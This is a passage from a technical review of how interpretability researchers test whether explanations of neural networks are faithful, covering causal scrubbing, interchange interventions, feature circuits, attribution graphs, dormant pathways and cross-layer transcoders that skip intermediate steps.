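| Scrambles the last number in the sum | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turns sin(x) into cos(x) | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Turns sin(x) into −sin(x) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Turns sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) into sin(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing outputs catches more false explanations than the other tests, but it still misses some. In the fourth row, two parts of the network compute sin(x) and a third cancels one of them. An explanation that includes only one of the sin(x) parts matches the output perfectly, even though it omits the other two parts.

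People who favor comparing average loss argue that comparing outputs is too strict. If two features interfere at random, an explanation that doesn't reproduce the exact pattern of interference will have a high KL divergence. But knowing that pattern wouldn't help predict whether the network's main mechanism will work on new data. The same standard would require a detailed explanation even of a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting.

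A critic of using average loss replied that a researcher can't know beforehand which effects are noise. A general solution probably includes parts that check for exceptions, and on a narrow dataset these may change outputs without improving the average loss. If the explanation omits them, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network won't generalise. A leftover memorised rule might do no net harm on the test data but ruin performance on other data.

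Both sides want to predict behaviour on new data, but the critic's argument is stronger, because calling an effect noise is a claim about the network, and an average that ignores the effect cannot support that claim. Random interference does exist, though, so a poor KL divergence doesn't show which part of an explanation is wrong. Also reporting the loss on individual inputs would be an easy improvement, and Scheurer and colleagues say that researchers at Redwood had begun to examine it.

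### Adding an adversary

Redwood Research's own remedy is to let an adversary add details to a hypothesis. A swap is then allowed only if it is consistent with both the original hypothesis and the added details. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

This works on several of the examples. The adversary can insist that the restraining head matters, which lowers the preference for the right name from 3 to 2. It can require the two halves of the noise term to come from the same input, which raises the error from 2 back to 4. It can also forbid swaps between easy and hard rounds in the guessing game, which lowers the average score from 2.6 to 0.25.

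Dividing the lists into groups, however finely, does not expose the false hypothesis about the program that adds 2. The error after a swap is 2, plus the new last number, minus the old one. The replacements in each group have the same average as the originals, so the average error stays at 2. A more aggressive adversary could choose the worst permitted replacement instead of a random one. If it always inserts 1, the error is 2 in half the runs and 4 in the other half, and the average of 3 exposes the false hypothesis.

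The aggressive version no longer gives each node the usual mixture of values, so damage caused by an unusual state may count against the hypothesis. A worst case is also less informative than an average about how wrong a hypothesis is. Even the milder version has trouble when the adversary tries to redraw the network in a way that doesn't fit the original hypothesis. The Alignment Research Center, which studies formal explanations of neural networks, had worked on essentially this problem without solving it. Chan and colleagues suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation.

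A simpler search for bad cases has already produced results. In work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, the researchers kept three published circuits intact and replaced everything outside them with values from other inputs. They tried a million pairs of inputs and replacements for each circuit and recorded the KL divergence from the full model's output:

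| Circuit's task | Average KL | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Completing Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst failures on the name task often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The two researchers suspect that some parts outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences but become active in romantic ones. An average can miss such parts. On the year task, the circuit's top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. The averages are high partly because the test is harsh. Its replacement sentences could have different places and objects as well as different names, whereas those in the original name task differed only in the names.

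### What the inventors made of their scores

Buck Shlegeris said he did not know how to interpret low scores. He thought it plausible that explanations scoring 20% or 50% were good enough for practical use in AI safety, but also plausible that they were "so wrong as to be basically useless". The failure modes make scores even harder to interpret, because some omissions lower a score while others raise it.

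Few researchers took up causal scrubbing. Shlegeris later suggested that this was partly because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad, which gives people who publish explanations little incentive to use it. He also said that the field wasn't very focused on checking whether its explanations were faithful, and that Redwood had failed to persuade many people that a low score revealed an important fault. Some readers had felt from the start that the method's standard for calling a circuit real was too strict. A defender replied that if a hypothesis were true, every swap it permits should preserve the network's performance. This is correct, but a researcher who claims to have found only the main part of a mechanism makes a weaker prediction.

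Another commenter thought Shlegeris was underrating the method's influence. The commenter had used their own version to check explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, which had held up well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges. Shlegeris agreed that the method had found some uses. These uses were all on toy or very small models, which fits his view that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger.

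Researchers still treat causal scrubbing as an ideal. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* defends mean ablation but states that full confidence in its circuits would ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as the two popular ways to validate a causal explanation.

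*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes how the more common circuit tests narrow causal scrubbing to checking whether a given path through the network matters for the task. These tests can show that a latent's connection to a later layer is needed, but they don't test what the latent means.

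## Do interventions on features show that the network uses them?

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave performance unchanged. By contrast, researchers who want to know what one latent does usually change it and look for an effect on the output.

### Deleting, amplifying and swapping a latent

To change latent j of an SAE from its current strength zⱼ to a new strength zⱼ′, a researcher can add its write direction to the activation vector in proportion to the change:

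x′ = x + (zⱼ′ − zⱼ)dⱼ

The other latents' contributions and the reconstruction error stay the same, and the later layers run on x′. Suppose latent 12 seems to represent that a passage is in French, and has a strength of 5 on a French sentence. Setting that strength to 0 removes the latent's contribution. If the model then stops giving French words higher probability, that behavior depended on something in the direction d₁₂. If nothing changes, the latent may still matter, because another part of the network may have compensated for its removal.

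If amplifying the latent, or adding it to an English sentence, makes the model switch to French, the direction is enough to cause the switch. Swapping in the latent's value from another text tests more narrowly whether the difference between the two texts affects the output through this latent.

All three experiments can show that later layers respond to the direction d₁₂, but not that the network has a variable of its own corresponding to the latent. Suppose the network represents "French" and "formal" separately, in directions f and g, and nearly all the French in the SAE's training text is formal. The SAE may learn a single latent that fires on formal French and writes f + g. Deleting that latent makes the output less French and less formal, as its description predicts, even though the network has two variables, not one. Only informal French or formal English would reveal the mistake.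 Even SAEs with mostly random write directions can do well on causal editing, as Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen decoders did.

*Causal Abstraction* points out that an ablation can show whether a network uses a concept, but not what values the concept can take or how the network uses them. To learn that, the researcher needs a hypothesis that predicts a particular new output for each swap.

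### Predicting the result of a swap

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we hypothesise that it first computes S = x + y, stores S at a certain node, and then adds z. We can test this with an interchange intervention, in which we run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but give the node the value it has on a source input, (4, 5, 6). The matching change in the hypothesised algorithm is to replace S = 3 with S = 9, so the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also return 12, although the correct sums for the two inputs are 6 and 15.

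The table shows four swaps into the same base input. In the last column, the hypothesis is wrong and the node holds only x.

| Source input | Predicted output | Output if the node holds x + y | Output if the node holds x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| (2, 1, 9) | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| (1, 6, 2) | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| (3, 2, 8) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This accuracy is 100% if the node holds x + y and 25% if it holds x. The one success in the last column occurs only because the source and the base happen to have the same y.

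If the two match after every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions as the network does. *Causal Abstraction* demonstrates this on a small hand-built network that receives two pairs of shapes and computes whether both pairs contain matching shapes or neither does. The algorithm, which has one intermediate variable for each pair, matched the network on every swap, including all 531,441 combinations in which both variables took their values from other inputs.

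The choice of test pairs affects the score. If every source is the same as its base, no value changes, and the score measures only ordinary accuracy. If many sources have the same S as the base, a node that the network doesn't use will often pass, because the output should stay the same in those pairs.

Causal scrubbing uses only sources of this last kind. With (1, 2, 3) as the reference, it could use (2, 1, 9) for the node but not (4, 5, 6). It would detect an ignored node by giving random values to everything that is unimportant under the hypothesis, including the part that really holds x + y. An interchange intervention replaces only the node's value. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, it detects the ignored node because the network's output stays at 6, while the algorithm run with the changed value gives 12. Causal scrubbing does not run the algorithm with a changed value and uses it only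 to choose inputs.

This explains one result in Jenner and colleagues' 2023 comparison, in which only causal scrubbing accepted an interpretation where every node passes on the whole input. Suppose we claim that our node holds all three numbers and that the output is their sum. Causal scrubbing can then swap the node's value only between identical inputs, so the claim passes. If the claim were true, an interchange intervention that gives the node its value from (4, 5, 6) would produce an output of 15, but the network returns 12.

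Like causal scrubbing, interchange interventions cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data.

### Circuits made of latents

Most behaviours involve many latents. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for the latents that two language models use to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They estimated how much each latent affected the choice of verb and kept those whose effect was above a threshold. The resulting circuits could also include error nodes, which carry whatever an SAE failed to reconstruct.

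They measured a circuit C by fixing every node outside it at its average value. Let m be the model's average preference for the correct verb, M the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every node is at its average. Then:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the preference is 3.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.5 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5)/(3.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. To measure completeness, Marks and colleagues ablate the circuit instead and calculate the same ratio for everything outside it, so the ideal completeness score is 0.

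If faithfulness is high, the circuit lacks nothing essential, at least while the other parts are held at their averages. If the completeness score is near 0, the rest of the model can't do the task alone. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the right verb, either of which is sufficient, and the circuit contains only one. The circuit's faithfulness is 1, but so is the faithfulness of everything outside it, so only the completeness score reveals the missing route. A wrong circuit can still pass both tests, as in Chan and colleagues' network with three modules. Neither score tests whether the descriptions of the circuit's latents are right, because those latents keep their actual values.

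About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. Explaining half of the performance with neurons took roughly 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. This comparison favors the latents because each error node is a whole vector, which Marks and colleagues acknowledge cannot fairly count as one neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the models and lowered the circuits' maximum faithfulness, while removing those from the attention and MLP layers did less damage.

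The completeness results are stronger evidence for the latents. Ablating only a few latents destroyed the models' ability to do the task, even with all the error nodes still in place. The same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. But the circuits that the researchers labelled by hand, with 86 and 223 nodes, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they left most of the behaviour unexplained.

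Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out parts of the model that oppose the right answer. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), therefore uses two scores, the average faithfulness of circuits of many sizes and their average distance from 1. On the task of choosing the right name, one method's circuits in Gemma-2-2B had an average faithfulness of 3.20. They helped the model give the right answer but described it poorly, because the full model's faithfulness is 1 by definition.

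### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph, the method of Ameisen and colleagues, describes how a model produced one token on one prompt, whereas a circuit describes how a model does a whole task. The graph is built from a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the MLP layers.

On its own, the replacement model is too inaccurate for this. For an 18-layer language model, the largest CLT reproduced the original's most likely next token on only half of a set of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add each MLP's reconstruction error back in as a constant, and hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at their original values. The local replacement model then gives exactly the original's output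 on that prompt, but because the construction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible output tokens and the reconstruction errors. The edge from latent s to latent t is the strength of s times a weight that is fixed for that prompt, and the edges into t add up to t's value before the threshold. Error nodes send edges to other nodes but receive none, so a researcher cannot trace an answer back past them. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes at the prompt's tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the model's refusal came from.

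Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit: it is the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. (It is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit, and its ideal value is 1.)

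Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. The completeness score uses a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the latent, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or about 0.67.

On a prompt about patent examiners, the CLT's graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. The replacement score differs more because errors accumulate along a path, and paths through separate transcoders tend to be longer. The graphs also need pruning to be readable. On one prompt, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

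Both scores describe the replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, Ameisen and colleagues intervene on it. They usually choose a group of related latents, replace the group's contribution with its negative, and check whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts.

In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. In the graph, one path works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the answer. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. This result fits the graph well, but a second one fits less well. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 produced 91, when the same reasoning would suggest 92.

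Some of these predictions could hardly fail. If latent A writes in a direction that latent B reads, weakening A must weaken B, because the connection between them is a fixed weight once attention is frozen. The real test is whether B then affects a third latent, C, as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and also measured such effects more broadly.

Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. The calculation ignored the sign of the effects, so it shows that the graphs identify important connections but not that they predict the direction of the effect. The researchers also perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, and one layer later the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised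 squared error of about 0.4. The match became much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes.

The case studies were also forgiving, because the researchers tried different ranges of layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect. They call the validation "very coarse". The tests freeze attention, so they can't show what determines where the model attends. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to it. The evidence supports broad claims about what groups of latents do over a few layers, but not every edge in a graph.

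### Dormant pathways

A more basic objection is that an intervention can create the very mechanism it seems to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised it against distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS does not start from a given latent. It searches for the direction v along which a swap makes the network behave as a hypothesis predicts. If x_A is the source activation and x_B the base activation, the swap produces:

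x_B + [(x_A − x_B) · v] v

Suppose the activation has two coordinates, and later layers use only the second. The first is 1 on the source input and −1 on the base input, so it tracks the concept we are looking for, but it doesn't affect the output. The second is 0 on both inputs, so replacing the whole base activation, (−1, 0), with the source activation, (1, 0), leaves the output unchanged.

Now let v be the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. A swap along v adds (1, 1) to the base activation and produces (0, 1). Later layers read the second coordinate, which is now 1, a value it had for neither input, and the output changes. The swap uses a coordinate that tracks the concept to activate a dormant one, and DAS will select this direction if it gives the predicted output.

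Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common inside MLPs. An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activation space don't affect its output. In the task of choosing the right name, they used DAS to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. They found similar directions in experiments on factual recall. These directions could explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer does not seem to store.

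In our example, the direction (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −1 on the output where v has an effect of +1, so one could instead say that the layer contains two real representations of the concept whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a network would contain such a pair.

Wu and colleagues disputed the dormant-pathway interpretation in 2024. A direction can be right even if it includes a coordinate that has no effect, which counts in favour of DAS. Suppose the second coordinate is also 1 on the source and −1 on the base, and the network uses it. A swap along the same v then turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), which is exactly the source activation. Swapping only the coordinate that later layers read distinguishes the two cases, because it has the full effect in this case and none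 in the earlier one.

The objection therefore does not apply to every swap along a learned direction. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction for the names' positions that was supported by further experiments on the mechanism. They consider directions in the residual stream less prone to the illusion than directions inside an MLP.

### When a part does more than the whole

Swapping the whole activation provides a check, because it involves no learned direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the output the other way. The dormant pathway is an extreme case, in which the two effects are +1 and −1, so swapping the whole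 has no effect.

Such excesses are common in published work. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that the excess comes largely from the training objective, which keeps rewarding a stronger effect even after the swap has done everything that changing the input would do. If they are right, the higher scores don't show that DAS has isolated the concept more cleanly.

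The researchers tested this on the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. With the usual objective, DAS directions for film-review sentences had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect in six small models. When they changed only the objective, to match the correct effect on each pair of inputs, the result was close to correct in all fourteen models they studied. Deeper inside the networks, the usual objective produced effects even at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

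So a larger effect is not stronger evidence that the network uses a direction. The usual accuracy score can hide this problem because it measures only whether the output matches the prediction, not how far the swap overshot.

Ordinary SAE latents have some protection against dormant pathways. These SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, so a latent that wrote in a direction along which real activations never vary would increase the reconstruction error. SAEs trained only to match the network's output lack this protection.

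### States the network never produces

The other main objection is that interventions put the network in states that no text would produce, so its response may reveal little about ordinary use. Swaps reduce this risk, as resampling does in causal scrubbing, but swapping only part of a state can still create an unnatural combination. In the dormant-pathway example, both inputs were ordinary, but the network would not produce the activation (0, 1) without intervention. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Grant and colleagues showed in 2026 that interventions can push states outside their usual distribution and activate hidden pathways.

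Amplification makes the problem worse. A latent's strength is never negative, so Ameisen and colleagues create a condition that cannot occur naturally when they set latents to the negative of their usual values. In one case, they had to multiply a latent by −5 before suppressing it clearly affected the answer. They suspect they need such strong interventions because their latents capture only part of each mechanism, and the rest counteracts the change. This is plausible, but a network might also respond to a large enough change in a direction it never uses.

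*Causal Abstraction* distinguishes controlling a model from explaining it. Steering it by adding a vector may change an activation that has the same value on every input. Swapping that activation between inputs would do nothing, so it can't explain why the network treats them differently, even though changing it is a useful way to control the output.

If two variables always change together, testing them separately requires an unnatural combination of values. For example, deleting the "French" latent while leaving all the latents for French words active creates a contradiction, and the model's response may partly reflect how it handles contradictions. A change in the output is more convincing if the model responds similarly to real texts that come close to the edited state, such as an English article that quotes a French poem.

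Researchers can also change how they train the directions. In 2026, Bao and colleagues proposed a version of DAS that tries to match the source run's whole next-token distribution instead of making one token as likely as possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe this version as a response to the usual objective's tendency to overfit.

### How SAE latents do on known variables

The second part of *MIB* tests whether a method can find a variable that researchers have named in advance. The variable might be the 1 that a person carries when adding 17 and 25. If the network has such a variable, replacing its value with the value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

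The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The researchers used labelled examples to learn which "neurons" (here, individual coordinates of the residual stream) or public SAE latents to swap. For DAS, they used the labels to learn the directions themselves.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
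| Country of a city | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| Language of a city | 63% | 58% | 55% | 47% |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| The carried 1 | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

DAS scored highest in every row, as expected, since it is trained to maximise the score. The comparison between latents and neurons is fairer because the same procedure selected both, and the latents scored lower every time. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the latents sometimes matched the neurons but showed no general advantage.

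The *MIB* result may be compatible with the finding of Marks and colleagues that a few latents can do what otherwise takes many neurons. Their experiments favoured small circuits, whereas *MIB* tests whether a method can change one variable without disturbing others. An SAE may concentrate a behaviour in few latents without separating the variables within it. The *MIB* result also covers only variables that researchers thought of beforehand, so it can't show how well SAEs find unexpected ones.

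Mueller and colleagues suggest that the scores for the carried 1 may also be low because the models have no such variable. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 is consistent with this, since Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to combine a last digit with an estimate of the total instead of carrying. However, that was a different model, and the methods in the table could all have missed a nonlinear representation of the carried 1.

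In a follow-up competition, one team added a nonlinear function to DAS and raised the scores for a city's continent, country and language to 84%, 70% and 72% (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The score for the carried 1 was 53%, no better than before.

Despite these gains, a sufficiently flexible method can compute a variable itself and then appear to find it in the network, as Sutter and colleagues had already shown in 2025. Arad and colleagues call for further controls to show that the network, rather than the added function, contains the variable.

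## Can a replacement component give the same outputs by a different mechanism?

A transcoder, like the nonlinear version of DAS, does some computation of its own. Ordinary training rewards it for being accurate and sparse, whether or not it uses the same mechanism as the MLP it replaces. In two small networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew, the replacement gave accurate outputs using a different mechanism.

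### A latent that memorises one input

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is −0.4, the neurons give 0 and 0.4. In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the layer's own neurons.

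Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an additional latent, which adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

The dot product p · x is the sum of the first three coordinates, and λ and b are learned constants. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. When the input is p, the sum is 3, so the latent fires with strength 1 and outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is correct. On other inputs, it fires only if the first three coordinates add up to more than 2, which is rare.

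This latent is useful because it increases sparsity. The transcoder would otherwise need three active latents on p, one for each nonzero coordinate, so using one instead lowers the average L0 by 0.1 if p makes up 5% of the data. The three ordinary latents must then stay off on p, and Olah found that their directions had rotated to keep them off. This rotation can cause errors on other inputs. For example, a latent that computes x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ is zero on p and correctly gives 0.6 on (0.6, 0, 0), but on (0.6, 0.6, 0) it gives 0.3 instead of 0.6. The change still lowers the training loss if the gain in sparsity outweighs the added error.

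According to Olah, a transcoder memorises an input that the network has not memorised only if the input recurs in the transcoder's training data and training penalises active latents. When he varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. Web text easily meets the repetition condition because it includes many copies of passages such as software licences.

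A latent for a repeated passage may be correct, because language models also memorise some passages. It is wrong here because the layer treats p like any other input. The latent makes y₁ depend on x₂ and x₃, but in the real layer y₁ depends only on x₁. Adding a penalty for differences between the replacement's derivatives and the layer's removed the latent.

Olah, who presents all this as preliminary, also notes a limit on how far the mechanisms can diverge. Each transcoder must predict the network's true state after a layer using only one nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same program. This limit doesn't rule out the absolute-value example, because there the mechanisms differ only within one step.

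Something similar may happen in language models. In a 2025 review of circuit research, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues discuss evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show latents that act like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. This case is less clear than Olah's because many separate latents might approximate a helix accurately. Olah would count that mainly as a loss of simplicity, which makes a mechanism harder to understand but does not misdescribe it.

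### A step that disappears

The limit is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because its latents can write to layers beyond the one they read. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible example from a real model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven with only Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaces them all with latents at layer 1.

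Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are meant to shorten the paths through the graph. They reduce the average path from the prompt to the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3, and one missing latent no longer breaks a long chain. But in the per-layer graph, the latents for Copenhagen also activate a latent for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

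Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, removed the "if" by building a network by hand. Its four inputs are each 1 for true or −1 for false, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

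h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one, whose output is above zero only if both XORs are true:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. Suppose the input (a, b, c, d) is (1, −1, −1, 1). Then e and h are both 1, f and g are both 0, and i = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the answer is "true". If d is −1 instead, c and d match, so h is 0, i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and the answer is "false".

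Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but used only eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is "true". On (1, −1, −1, 1), for example, a single latent fires and writes the correct values of e, f, g and h to the first layer's output and the correct value of i to the second layer's. The other four latents each detect that one of the XORs is false. When d changes to −1, two or three latents fire, and their contributions to i cancel out.

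The CLT is therefore a lookup table from the inputs to the answer. It contains the intermediate values but never uses them. If we set e to 0 after the first layer has processed (1, −1, −1, 1), the network's i becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. But the CLT still gives 1, because it has already written the answer and none of its active latents reads e.

Separate transcoders for the two layers did better. The second-layer transcoder read only e, f, g and h, and fired only when the answer was "true". It could have learned a lookup table too, because the original inputs were still in the residual stream.

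The CLT matches the network's state after every layer on every possible input, so it would count as perfectly faithful under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which compares activations layer by layer. It fails under Ameisen and colleagues' definition, which compares responses to a disturbance. The sorting argument does not apply here because it assumes that each step works from the memory left by the previous one, whereas a CLT latent can prepare a later result in advance.

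Researchers sometimes treat matching outputs as enough evidence that a decomposition is good. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looked for certain circuits in models of four sizes and did not find them in the smallest. The paper rules out a poor decomposition as the explanation because the replacement model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The hand-built example shows that this doesn't follow, since a replacement can give the same outputs as a network every time and still have no latents for one of the network's steps.

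### Why writing to more layers costs so little

A shallow network can often imitate a deep one, but it may need many more neurons to do so. We might therefore expect a sparsity penalty to push a CLT towards the network's real intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues reply that once a latent is active, writing to further layers adds almost nothing to the penalty. A TopK CLT limits only the number of active latents, so it doesn't penalize these extra writes.

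The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use does take the write directions into account. For each latent, it is proportional to

tanh(c × ‖d‖ × z)

Here z is the latent's strength, c is a constant, and ‖d‖ is the length of the vector made by joining all the latent's write directions end to end. Suppose a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length √4, or 2, by Pythagoras, whereas the vectors of four separate latents would have lengths adding up to 4. The tanh function increases the single latent's advantage because it levels off at 1. If c × z is 1, the single latent's penalty is tanh(2), or 0.96, and the four separate latents' penalties total 4 × tanh(1), or 3.05.

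A CLT therefore incurs a much lower penalty if an early latent can replace several later ones. This is desirable when the later latents would only have repeated the same feature, but the penalty falls by the same amount when the early latent skips a real step. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training CLTs, still applies its penalty to the joined vector.

The scores used to compare attribution graphs may not reveal the problem either. The replacement score favours short paths because they pick up fewer errors, so a shortcut that skips a real step can raise the score. In the 2025 review by Lindsey and colleagues, CLTs generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters. CLTs therefore account for the output better, but this does not show that the model itself uses the shorter paths.

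### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Lange and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens. Both had about 10,000 latents per layer, of which 12 to 15 were active on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly in the same way, had a similar number in every layer. The uneven pattern therefore seems to come from the CLT design, not from GPT-2's activations.

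They also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on dozens of prompts, including memorised passages, news articles and sentences they wrote themselves. The contributions to the most likely next token were spread fairly evenly over the layers with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from latents in the first two layers with a CLT. This comparison is less well controlled than the one for GPT-2, because different groups trained the CLT and the per-layer transcoders.

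Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows that the CLT skipped any steps. If a feature appears early and persists through many layers, a faithful CLT should represent it with one early latent, as it may have done for Copenhagen. Using one early latent would also shift activity and attribution towards the early layers.

The third piece of evidence is a single case in which the two kinds of graph lead to different explanations. The MIT licence, a common software licence, includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, two groups of latents combine to predict it. One promotes forms of the word such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another verb in the same form. On this account, the model mostly uses general grammar and adds a few memorised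 details.

The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb-list latents. Its important latents connected mainly to latents in the first two layers, which either identified particular tokens or were active almost everywhere. This suggests that the model just reproduces a memorised licence.

Lange and colleagues tested the verb-list latents on texts other than the licence. The latents fired in the expected place in 11 of 20 new texts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". Suppressing them in an invented licence also moved the prediction from the present tense to forms such as "printing".

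The effect therefore isn't specific to the MIT licence, which makes pure memorisation a less plausible explanation. But as with other interventions on latents, this doesn't establish that the model has a separate variable for lists of verbs.

Lange and colleagues call their evidence from language models indirect because nobody knows the models' true circuits. The model might recite the licence, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate steps in the per-layer transcoders would not exist in the model. They also point out that their hand-built network has only 16 possible inputs. A lookup table for ordinary language might be far too large, which would force a CLT to learn more of the real steps.

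### Objections and attempted fixes

One commenter asked whether it matters that the CLT found a one-layer solution, since a single MLP layer can compute the whole function. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and this network used two steps. The same commenter thought the licence case showed only that one CLT had missed one intermediate feature. The researchers replied that the training objective encourages such omissions, so this one is unlikely to be isolated, and that they were working on more cases. The objective does create that incentive, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it changes an explanation.

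A more direct test would stop a later layer in the original model from receiving an earlier layer's contribution. The behaviour should survive if the layers merely reinforce the same feature, but fail if the later layer turns that contribution into something new. This test is easy in the hand-built network because each value has its own direction. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the right direction, and another part of the model might compensate for its removal.

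Lange and colleagues also suggested changes to CLT training, which they had not yet tested:

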